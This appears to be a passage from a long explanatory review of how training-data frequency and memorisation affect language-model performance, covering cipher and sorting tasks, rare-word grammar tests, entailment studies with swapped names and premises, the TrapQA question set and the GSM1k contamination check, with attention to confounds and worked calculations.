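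Pig Latin, a children's code, moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its variants differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". Researchers found 68 examples of the "way" variant in the Pile and 8 of the "hay" variant, and GPT-4 was more accurate on the more common variants. These counts are tiny and come from a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, although C4 gave similar proportions.

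The sorting tests included a comparison in which no effect was expected, between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. Descending order appears in C4 only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, while alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 did much worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order, but its scores for the two ways of sorting numbers were almost the same.

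Counting raised a different problem, because large numbers are rarer than small ones and also take longer to count to. The researchers picked numbers at least twice as frequent as each of their four nearest neighbours, two on either side, and compared accuracy on each number with accuracy on its neighbours. This kept the average list length equal. Both models did much better on the frequent numbers. A test of leave figures could use the same design if the middle figure is much more frequent near "annual leave" than the figures around it.

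Input probability made little or no difference to GPT-4's accuracy at reversing words, encoding Pig Latin or forming acronyms, so a study that varies only the input may find no effect even in a model that depends heavily on familiar outputs. The exception in the table is birthdays, where a large effect would be expected because the model can't work out the answer from the name and must have learned it in training.

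### Whether the rare versions are simply harder

Even if all these figures are correct, the rare versions might be harder, in which case a model would do worse on them no matter how often it had seen them.

A version can be "more difficult" because it needs more steps, or because the solver has had less practice with the same steps. Only extra steps would be a rival explanation, since the frequency explanation is that the solver has had less practice. Both lower scores, which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and it isn't obvious how much of that is lack of practice.

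The results for shifts of 1, 2 and 3 are the best evidence against the objection that complexity explains the errors. If larger shifts are harder because they need more counting, accuracy on a shift of 2 should fall between the other two. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1, 2% on a shift of 2 and 76% on a shift of 3. It is hard to think of a measure of complexity that would explain why the score for a shift of 2 is so much lower than both of the others.

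The comparison between shifts of 13 and 12 is less secure because a shift of 13 is slightly easier for a reason unrelated to frequency. Thirteen is half of 26, so moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same letter. A model that shifts in the wrong direction therefore still decodes a 13-letter shift correctly, but it would produce nonsense with a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, so it can't explain the success with them.

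Second-letter acronyms are also a doubtful match for first-letter ones, because a model processes tokens and may need an extra step to find a letter in the middle of one. McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. This shows that the models could identify the letters in a token, but not that they could pick out the second letter as easily as the first.

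Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, developed a more general reply. They changed a normally unstated assumption in familiar tasks. For instance, they asked models to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or to run Python code as if the language numbered list items from one instead of zero. In base 10, 34 + 28 is 62. In base 9, 4 and 8 make one nine with three left over, so the answer is 63. The procedure is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. The set has 11 such tasks, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among the models tested.

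Models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. To test whether the models had misinterpreted the unusual instructions, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are easy questions that a model can answer correctly only if it applies the new assumption. For base 9, a check might ask which number comes after 28. The answer is 30, but a model still using base 10 would give 29. GPT-4 usually did well on these checks and still did worse on the altered tasks.

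A comprehension check largely rules out the possibility that the model misunderstood the instructions. It is weaker evidence against the altered task being harder, because the check tests one step and the task may require many. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of single letters right under a common cipher and 98% under a rare one. It would pass a comprehension check with either cipher. But a 40-letter sentence is correct only if every letter is. If errors are independent, the model gets 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 96% of sentences right under the common cipher and 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% under the rare one. A small difference in accuracy per step can therefore produce a large gap in the final score, and a comprehension check can't show what causes that difference in accuracy.

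Researchers could reply more convincingly by measuring accuracy per step as well as per answer, or by finding a pair in which the rare version is easier by any ordinary standard, such as a shift of 2 (rare) and a shift of 3 (common). They could also compare models with people who have practised both versions equally, but McCoy and colleagues didn't test people.

### Where the effects stand in newer models

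Both sets of tests date from 2023, and models have since become far better at such tasks. McCoy and colleagues asked for the answer directly in most of their tests. When they let GPT-4 work through ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the earlier tests. The probability of the output still had a large effect, with o1 decoding 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared.

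The effect of frequency might have disappeared only because o1 was getting nearly everything right, and a test on which a model scores close to 100% can't show that frequency has stopped mattering. To check, the researchers made two of the tests harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters as well, and it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. On the cipher test, o1 handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was an ordinary sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was odd.

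OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users but reports its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Ciphers showed a similar difference in tokens, while Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting did not. Token counts are useful when accuracy is near its limit, but a task with more steps would also take more tokens, so they don't show that the rarer version is harder because it is rare.

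Nobody seems to have published a full rerun on 2026 models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write better prompts, comes closest. One of its tests had models decode seven-letter words with all 25 shift ciphers. With a standard step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got under 1% right, GPT-4o about 80% and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, 98%. An average of 98% over 25 shifts leaves almost no room for lower accuracy on the rare ones. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the result doesn't show how models do on improbable outputs, which were the hardest for o1.

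Formatting errors can be mistaken for an effect of frequency. When a prompt told o3-mini to devise a strategy first, its accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in the wrong format. If a rare version of a task leads to more badly formatted answers, careless scoring will make frequency appear to affect accuracy. Differences in written reasoning can have a similar influence. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o wrote out every letter when decoding a message and got it right, but when encoding one it gave the result immediately and got it wrong. A comparison between the two tasks would then partly measure how often the model wrote out its working.

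The effect of output probability is well documented in models up to o1, but detecting the effect of task frequency now requires harder items. The original ciphers are probably too easy for today's best models. Anyone repeating the work would benefit from trying the items on the model first and adjusting the difficulty until it makes a fair number of errors on the common version.

### Rare words in familiar grammar

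For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs covering 67 grammatical contrasts in English. BLiMP uses mostly common words, and they had to replace those with rare ones without changing the grammar.

An earlier version of White and Arase's *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, from March 2026, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in BLiMP's sentences with others of a chosen frequency. For example, "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 79.7% on the original sentences, 72.5% when the replacements were common words, and 70.8% when they were very rare. About four-fifths of the total loss therefore came from the swapping itself, which made sentences less natural, and only 1.7 points came from rarity.

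Any study that swaps words needs a control condition that replaces common words with other common words. Without one, White and Arase could easily have reported a frequency effect five times too large.

For the September version, they stopped editing finished sentences and generated new ones from BLiMP's templates. They added thousands of words to its vocabulary, each labelled with the properties the templates rely on, such as whether a noun refers to a living thing or a verb takes an object. They drew words from the three frequency bands and produced 1,000 pairs per contrast in each band, or 201,000 pairs in all. Names and grammatical words like "this" stayed common. The new sentences with common words were only slightly harder for models than the original BLiMP, with a median loss of 1.6 points.

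The small loss of accuracy that they found (0.6 to 2.6 points) would be easy to misread without separate scores for likelihood and accuracy. Take the pairs "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". Suppose a model gives them these log-probabilities:

common words: −30 for the grammatical sentence, −33 for the ungrammatical one

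rare words: −50 for the grammatical sentence, −53 for the ungrammatical one

The rare words lower the scores of the grammatical sentence and its partner by 20 points each. The sentence with "this" still scores 3 points higher, as it did with common words, so the model is right both times. Someone who looked only at likelihood would wrongly conclude that the model can't handle rare words. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the rare words had any effect on the scores.

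The real figures are similar. The average natural-log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, making each word about 13 times less likely on average. The margin between the two sentences hardly changed. It fell from 2.86 to 2.62 in Gemma-4-31B, the model that lost the most accuracy, and rose slightly in Mistral-7B.

Some differences between the bands remained. Sentences averaged just under eight words in every band, but the average number of tokens rose from 9.7 to 14.0. When White and Arase compared only pairs with nearly the same number of tokens, the average loss was 2.4 points instead of 1.5, so the extra tokens don't explain the loss. They also checked how often neighbouring words, such as a verb and its object, occur together in a large corpus of American English. In the very rare sentences, 86% of these combinations never appeared in the corpus,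 compared with 18% in the common ones. Models evidently don't need to have seen a particular verb with a particular noun to get the grammar right.

The larger losses came mostly where the right answer depends on the particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but can't normally flounce it. The form of the two verbs doesn't show this difference. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one set of passives, and by 7.5 points where the model had to match "himself" or "herself" to the gender of a noun. It fell little on number agreement, which English usually marks with a visible ending.

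Rare words improved accuracy in a few cases. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb must agree with "lieutenant", but "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence, which makes the model more likely to choose "have". This effect is weaker with rarer nouns, and accuracy on one such contrast rose by 9 points. Common words can therefore provide misleading cues as well as helpful ones, so they are not a neutral baseline.

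The measured effect of word rarity also depends on the scoring method. White and Arase tested whether models can distinguish verbs that can drop their object, as in "she ate", from verbs that can't. Accuracy measured by log-probability was already low with common words, at 66.6%, and barely changed with very rare ones, at 65.0%. When they instead asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6%.

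Three native speakers of English judged 720 of the pairs, including eight contrasts on which models had got worse. On those eight, the share of pairs they couldn't decide about rose from 16% with common words to 33% with very rare ones, and they said more often that they didn't know the words. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 98% to 88%. So rare words made these contrasts harder for people as well, and some of the items were probably ambiguous. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three people had answered correctly, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so faulty items can explain some of the effect but apparently not all of it.

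Finally, some grammatical constructions allow few or no rare words. English has only a few verbs that behave like "seem", for example, and most of them are common. When the generator ran out of suitable words, it used the ones closest in frequency, and in four of the contrasts none of the grammatical "very rare" sentences had a key word in the very rare band. White and Arase treat these results with caution. Because a dataset's label may not match its contents, researchers should report how many items have the intended frequency.

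### Rules for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute the view that models only reproduce familiar patterns, an impression that frequency effects can give. They described fictional languages whose rules combine features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and asked models to write in them. The prompts contained no sample output for the models to copy, and following familiar word patterns would often have produced the wrong answer.

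The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OLMo model, a Llama base model and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, collecting 50 outputs for each rule. Some tests checked whether a model followed an instruction to use something or merely repeated what the prompt mentioned. Others changed how words relate in meaning or asked for translations into the invented language. At least one model clearly followed every rule, most models followed most of them, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly.

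That is good evidence that models can apply a rule they have never seen in use. McCoy and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They said that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, and a model can succeed at a rare task and still do worse than it would at a common one. Wu and colleagues also found that models usually beat chance on the altered tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves describe familiar patterns as a powerful constraint on what the models wrote, and the Llama base model followed the rules less strongly than the others.

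The experiment can't show how much the unfamiliar rules lowered the models' performance, because it had no matched version of the tasks with familiar rules. Measuring this would require giving the same models a second set of instructions, with the same length and number of rules, that describes features common in real languages.

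## Testing whether the model remembers the answer or works it out

A model that gives the right answer may have worked it out from the text in front of it, or it may have remembered it from training. Comparing common with rare material doesn't separate the two, because a common statement is easier both to remember and to reason about. Researchers instead change the test so that a model relying on memory would behave differently from one that reasons. They have four main ways of doing this:

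| Design | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the premise | The statement the model has to reason from | The conclusion it has to judge | The model accepts familiar conclusions that no longer follow |
| Swap the names | The people, places or companies | The logic and the correct answer | The model changes its answers |
| Ask for each fact separately | Nothing, but short extra questions cover the facts needed | The combined question | The model has the facts and still gets the combined question wrong |
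| Write a fresh test set | Every question | The type of task and its difficulty | The model scores lower on the new questions |

All four tests would work on the handbook error. If a researcher replaces the page on leave with one on parking, the model should stop concluding that staff get 20 days. Changing the company's name should not change its answer. Asking separately what the page grants to full-time staff, and whether this employee is full-time, would show whether the model could find the facts it needed. If the model did well on a public collection of handbook questions, testing it on a new collection of the same difficulty would show whether it had seen the old one.

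### A conclusion that no longer follows

McKenna and colleagues considered this sort of case in 2023, giving an HR rulebook as an example of a text that a model might fail to use, relying instead on something in its training data. They used Levy/Holt, a set of entailment items in which the premise and the hypothesis mention the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

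The researchers replaced the relation in each premise with a random one that takes the same kinds of names. The Bush premise became "George Bush resided in Texas". Most residents of Texas aren't politicians, so the correct answer is now no, but the hypothesis is as familiar as before. A model that reasons from the premise should reject nearly all of these items.

They estimated attestation by asking each model whether the hypothesis alone was true. Models were more likely to accept a false entailment when they had called its hypothesis true, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. Its acceptance rate fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for items whose hypothesis it had called true, and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others.

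A variant of the design removes the information from the premise. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise in part of SNLI with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the items whose hypotheses tend to give the label away, and for 28.1% of the items whose hypotheses don't. Chance is 33.3%. This measures how well a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone, but the model could be relying on either wording habits in the dataset or remembered facts. McKenna and colleagues' test is more specific, because it sorts the hypotheses by whether the model classifies them as true.

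### Could mislabelled items explain the ratio?

A random premise will sometimes entail the hypothesis. McKenna and colleagues checked their items by hand and found that 9.6% were true entailments and 3.8% were undecidable. When a model accepts a true entailment, the test counts the correct answer as an error.

This would do little harm if the accidents were spread evenly, but they may not be. A vague, general statement such as "George Bush has been to Texas" is likely to be one that the model calls true, and plenty of random premises about Bush and Texas would entail it. Suppose that the model calls 40% of the hypotheses true, and that 15% of those items are accidental entailments, against 6% of the rest. That matches the overall figure:

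0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 6% = 9.6%

A perfect model would accept only the true entailments, which make up 15% of one group and 6% of the other. Its ratio would be 2.5, higher than that of any model in the study, even though it would have no bias.

So the ratio can't settle the matter, but the absolute rates can help. GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% and 18.8%, far more than 15% and 6%. If it accepted every accidental entailment, its real error rates on the remaining items would be:

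(41.3 − 15) / (100 − 15) ≈ 31%

(18.8 − 6) / (100 − 6) ≈ 14%

The ratio is still about 2.3. Even if the model called the hypothesis true in every accidental entailment, making these items 24% of the group whose hypotheses it called true, the corrected rates would be about 23% and 19%. The gap would disappear entirely only if the undecidable items also counted as true entailments and about 60% of them were in that group. Mislabelling therefore probably explains only a small part of GPT-3.5's result. The paper gives exact rates only for GPT-3.5, and the argument would be weaker for a model that accepted fewer items overall.

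The 40%, 15% and 6% are invented. A researcher can instead check about a hundred items in each group by hand and report each group's rate of true entailment separately.

### The same logic with different names

If a model recalls a statement through the names in it, changing the names should prevent the recall. McKenna and colleagues tested this on the original items, where half the entailments are true. They replaced each name with another of the same type, so the correct answer stayed the same. "India exports tons of rice" became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" when they drew names from the rarest 5% in a news collection, and "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" when they drew from the most common 5%. In a third version, they used placeholders, as in "location X exports tons of food Y".

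Keeping the type the same matters because a verb can change its meaning with its object. For example, running a company entails different things from running a program.

GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of true entailments (its recall) with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA's recall fell from 68.4% to 53.7% with common names, and PaLM's from 76.2% to 52.4%. Common names lowered recall more than rare ones in all three models, whereas more exposure generally helps models answer factual questions. McKenna and colleagues suggest that extensive training text about a place makes it harder for a model to draw a new inference about that place.

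However, recall can fall simply because a model says yes less often. GPT-3.5's precision, the share of its acceptances that were correct, rose from 62.4% to 68.8% with the common names. Because half the items are true entailments, these figures imply that it accepted about 74% of all items before the swap and 40% after it. It rejected many more entailments, both true and false, so its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The swap therefore mostly made the model less willing to say yes. This would be expected if familiar statements had been prompting it to say yes, but odd sentences about Helsinki's apples might make a model cautious for other reasons.

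The results were also less consistent on RTE-1, an older entailment test with longer and more varied sentences. GPT-3.5's recall fell by 16 points with common names, but PaLM's fell by only 2, and LLaMA's rose by 8 with rare names.

### Items on which memory gives the wrong answer

To measure how much these habits affect performance, McKenna and colleagues divided the items according to whether memory would give the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the conclusion is well known, so a model that accepts any statement it has memorised gets this item right. They call such an item consistent with the bias. Swapping the two statements makes the item adversarial to the bias, because "Google bought YouTube" is also well known but doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube", since a company can come to own another without buying it. The entailment from "Apple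 bought Samsung" to "Apple owns Samsung" is adversarial too, because it holds even though no model was trained on text saying that Apple owns Samsung.

The researchers compared the two groups with a measure that doesn't depend on how readily a model says yes. They turned each answer into a score from 0 to 1 using the probability that the model gave it. A yes with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.9, and a no with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.1. By moving the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes, they could trace how precision changes with recall. The area under that curve (AUC) summarises how well the scores separate true entailments from false ones. A model that guesses gets an area equal to the share of true entailments, so they rescaled the result:

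normalised AUC = (AUC − AUC for guessing) / (100% − AUC for guessing)

LLaMA's AUC was 65% on the balanced items the researchers used to choose their prompts. Guessing gives 50%, so the normalised value is (65 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 30%.

| Model | Names | Memory gives the right answer | Memory gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Original | 65.5% | 8.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | Placeholders | 52.1% | 34.4% |
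| GPT-3.5 | Original | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Placeholders | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| PaLM-540B | Original | 79.1% | 31.5% |
| PaLM-540B | Placeholders | 58.1% | 46.6% |

With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were little better than guessing on the adversarial items. But they were not relying purely on memory, because a model that did would rank these items exactly backwards, and its normalised AUC would be about −39% with equal numbers of true and false entailments. Replacing the names with placeholders narrowed the gap in all three models, so the names probably contributed to it.

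All of this depends on a doubtful measurement, because the same model judges both whether a hypothesis is true and whether it follows from the premise. Some quirk of the wording could push both answers towards yes. The prompts increase this risk by making "True" and "Entailment" both option A. A general preference for A wouldn't create a link between the two answers, but a preference triggered only by some phrasings could. Shuffling the option letters would be a simple precaution.

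McKenna and colleagues checked for quirks of individual models. They had the three models vote on whether each hypothesis was true, reasoning that models trained separately on different text shouldn't share quirks, and then split the items by the majority verdict. The gap between the two groups grew slightly for LLaMA, from 57 to 59 points, and for PaLM, from 48 to 52. For GPT-3.5 it shrank from 74 to 47, which is still large. A quirk of GPT-3.5 may account for the 27-point drop, or the vote may be a poorer guide to what GPT-3.5 has stored.

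The vote can't rule out habits all three models share, such as calling any plausible statement true. It also can't show that a statement was in the training text. To show that, researchers would have to search the text or use a model whose training data they had deliberately added statements to.

### Rare premises and general conclusions

McKenna and colleagues suspected that models also use a cruder rule, accepting an entailment whenever the premise is rarer than the hypothesis. The rule often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run".

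To prevent the models from relying on memory, the researchers combined the random premises with the placeholders. GPT-3.5 labelled only two of the hypotheses true, while LLaMA and PaLM labelled 6.2% and 3.9% of them true. The researchers dropped the third of the items in which the premise and hypothesis were closest in frequency. On the rest, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when the premise was less common than the hypothesis as when it was more common. The effect was smaller with the original names, so the models may fall back on frequency when they can't recall an answer.

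Accidental entailments are a bigger concern here than in the memory test. A rare, specific premise is more likely than a common, general one to entail the hypothesis by chance. The models also accepted fewer items without the names, so any true entailments would make up more of what they accepted. If 12% of the items with rarer premises and 6% of the others were true entailments, a perfect model would show the same ratio as PaLM. The frequency result therefore needs a separate manual check more than the memory result does.

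On the original entailment items, frequency had a smaller effect than memory. The average normalised AUC was 10 points lower where the frequency rule gave the wrong answer, and 16 points lower when the names were placeholders. The researchers say they had only proxy counts, which may have hidden part of the effect.

### Retests on newer models

The biases have persisted beyond the three models of 2023. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-premise test on two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and a small Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The study reported the difference between the two acceptance rates instead of the ratio, with cut-offs that made every model right on half of the items. These cut-offs make the models comparable but don't show how often each would err in normal use. The differences ranged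 from 19 points for Llama-3-70B to 33 for Mistral-7B.

Examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference in every model, for instance from 23 to 14 points in Llama-3-8B. Although these examples made that model less influenced by memory, they also lowered its AUC on the ordinary entailment items from 67% to 62%.

Swapping the names had a similar effect. Llama-3-70B's AUC fell from 77% to 72% with rare names and to 70% with common ones, which produced sentences like "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris". SNLI mostly describes unnamed people, so Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT swap ordinary nouns instead, turning a gift of an apple into a gift of a book. AUC still fell by between 7 and 10 points. Stored facts about the world can't explain this drop, because a model wouldn't have a stored fact about whether John gave Mary an apple. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen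 SNLI itself in training. Mistakes in the rewriting could also lower the scores, although the researchers found none in the 50 rewritten items they inspected.

Two months later, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, retested the frequency rule on the same four models. AUC was 8 to 14 points lower on items where the rule gives the wrong answer. They then tested versions of the models given extra training on entailments with made-up facts, such as that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London and therefore died there. The extra training widened the gap in every model. In Llama-3-8B, for example, AUC rose from 74% to 85% where the rule works, but only from 62% to 63% where it fails.

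In the earlier study, the same kind of extra training had cut the effect of memory in Llama-3-8B from 23 points to 6. The training seems to have taught the models to rely less on remembered facts and more on word frequency. It would have looked like a successful repair if only the effect of memory had been measured, or like a new problem if only the effect of word frequency had been.

It isn't certain that the models use frequency itself. Cheng, Wang and Steedman looked up pairs of verbs in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and found that general verbs were on average about three times as common as the specific verbs below them. A model that correctly prefers inferences from specific to general would therefore appear to follow frequency. To tell whether a model is using meaning or frequency, researchers need entailments in which the general word is rarer. For example, "She ate the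 berries" entails "She ingested the berries", but "ate" is much more common than "ingested". A model that understands the words should accept this entailment, while one that relies on frequency should tend to reject it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, used the memory bias instead of trying to remove it. They had a model rewrite a premise into several versions that it treated as true, asked about the entailment in each version, and combined the answers.

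Work from 2026 mostly comes at the problem through formal logic. A shared task that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes asked systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid, and penalised them if their verdicts depended on whether the content was believable. "All mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly" is valid, and a system should accept it as readily as a sensible argument of the same form. The scoring formula is:

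score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects the verdicts. The score equals the accuracy when the content effect is 0 and falls to about 59% of the accuracy when it is 1. The formula gives higher scores to systems that resist the bias, but it combines accuracy and the content effect, which a study of causes needs to keep separate.

### Asking for each fact separately

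When a model gets a question wrong, it may not have known the facts, or it may have known them and failed to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) introduces TrapQA, which is meant to separate these explanations.

Its main part is 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, removed the names and used software to find the pairs whose profiles were most alike. Gemini then wrote a short description that fits both members of a pair, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten, who is the correct answer, and Albert Einstein.

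The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. The separation matters because an earlier question can influence a later answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), a study of how models revise their conclusions, one Gemma 4 model appeared free of confirmation bias until the researchers reversed the order of the questions.

Hu and colleagues tested four model families without web access, each at two levels of reasoning effort. In the main setting, the models saw only the two names and the description.

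| Model | Reasoning | Wrong scientist | Wrong when both facts were right | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
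| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

Models did much better when they knew both facts, but in most settings more than half of the errors came from questions on which they had both facts right. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. So the questions are answerable, and the models can compare two profiles when both are in the prompt. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Gemini wrote the questions.

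Models that answered both questions about a pair correctly may not have known both facts, since they could have got a yes/no question right by luck. The two questions always have opposite answers, so a model that says yes to everything gets exactly one right. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't help when a model knows one fact and guesses the other. Half of those guesses will be right, so for every such case with one correct answer, there should be another with two that looks like full knowledge.

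In the published counts, GPT-5.2 at high effort got exactly one fact right for 362 questions, and chose the wrong scientist in 133 of them. If it knew one fact and guessed the other wrongly in all 362, then about 362 more questions would be counted as having both facts right only because it guessed correctly. Those questions would account for about 133 of the 159 errors GPT-5.2 made when it had both facts right. By the same calculation, correct guesses would account for only 18 of Gemini's 74 errors at high effort. This is a worst case, since a model may also miss a fact because it firmly believes something false. But the result is much more secure for Gemini than for GPT-5.2. Asking each factual question several times in different words would help to show how many correct answers were guesses.

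The extra questions also cover only the deciding fact. A model might answer correctly that Witten has no Nobel Prize but reject him because it gets a different fact wrong, namely that he gave the Gibbs Lecture. Supplying the profiles would fix this kind of ignorance as well as a failure to use known facts, so the near-perfect scores with profiles don't distinguish between the two.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency. In their theory, a prompt activates two competing associations, and the one that was more common in training can win even when the prompt supports the other. In the simplest version, they assume that the prompt doesn't alter the relative weight of the two, in which case the more frequent association wins almost by definition. A more general version lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to some factor B:

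weight of shortcut / weight of correct association ≥ (frequency of shortcut / frequency of correct association) / B²

If B is 10, the theory guarantees that the shortcut outweighs the correct association only when the shortcut appeared more than 100 times as often in training.

Hu and colleagues assumed these frequencies and did not measure them in a training corpus. They say so plainly, and add that they can't identify frequency as the only cause of the errors. Their closest substitute for a measurement is a fame score based on each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what frequency would predict. GPT-5.2 at high effort was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that the relevant association must be between a scientist and a particular award, job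 or university. That is reasonable, and someone could test it by running the questions on an OLMo model and counting how often each name appears near each award in its training text.

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions in which an obvious answer conflicts with a practical requirement. They resemble a well-known puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is the usual advice for that distance, but the car has to be there. The error rates were 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

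The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so missing knowledge about particular people can't explain these errors. But some items seem debatable. In one, someone needs to mention a spare cable to a lighting operator who is running cues during a live show. The correct answer is to send a message over the headset rather than tap the operator and speak, although either could distract the operator. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand, and comparing the models' answers with people's on the rest would show how many ambiguous ones remain. Minimal pairs would also help identify the shortcut. If the short distance causes the errors, a model that recommends walking to the car wash should change its answer when the distance becomes five kilometres, although the car needs to be there in both cases.

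### A new copy of an old test

GSM8K's school maths problems are public, and Xu found many of them in web crawls, so models may well have been trained on them. To measure how much this inflates scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the price at which he should sell them to make $24.

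A fresh test set is only useful if it is as hard as the old one. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the solver's answer differed from the writer's. This check and a final audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which makes them harder for models, so the researchers removed another 170 to match the two sets more closely.

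They also checked the match in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be a little easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K was published, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is limited because both models are so poor at maths that their scores on the two sets could hardly differ.

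The researchers wrote everything by hand because using text from language models risks contamination and can introduce clues that give away the answer. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three models wrote entailment items, and a small classifier could correctly label 86 to 96% of them from the hypothesis alone.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, but the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops could often solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

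A model may therefore have seen a test without depending on it, because remembering the problems adds little if the model can solve them anyway. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the leading developers had instead filtered GSM8K out of their data more carefully. They thought this less likely because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be strange for the company to clean the data for just one model.

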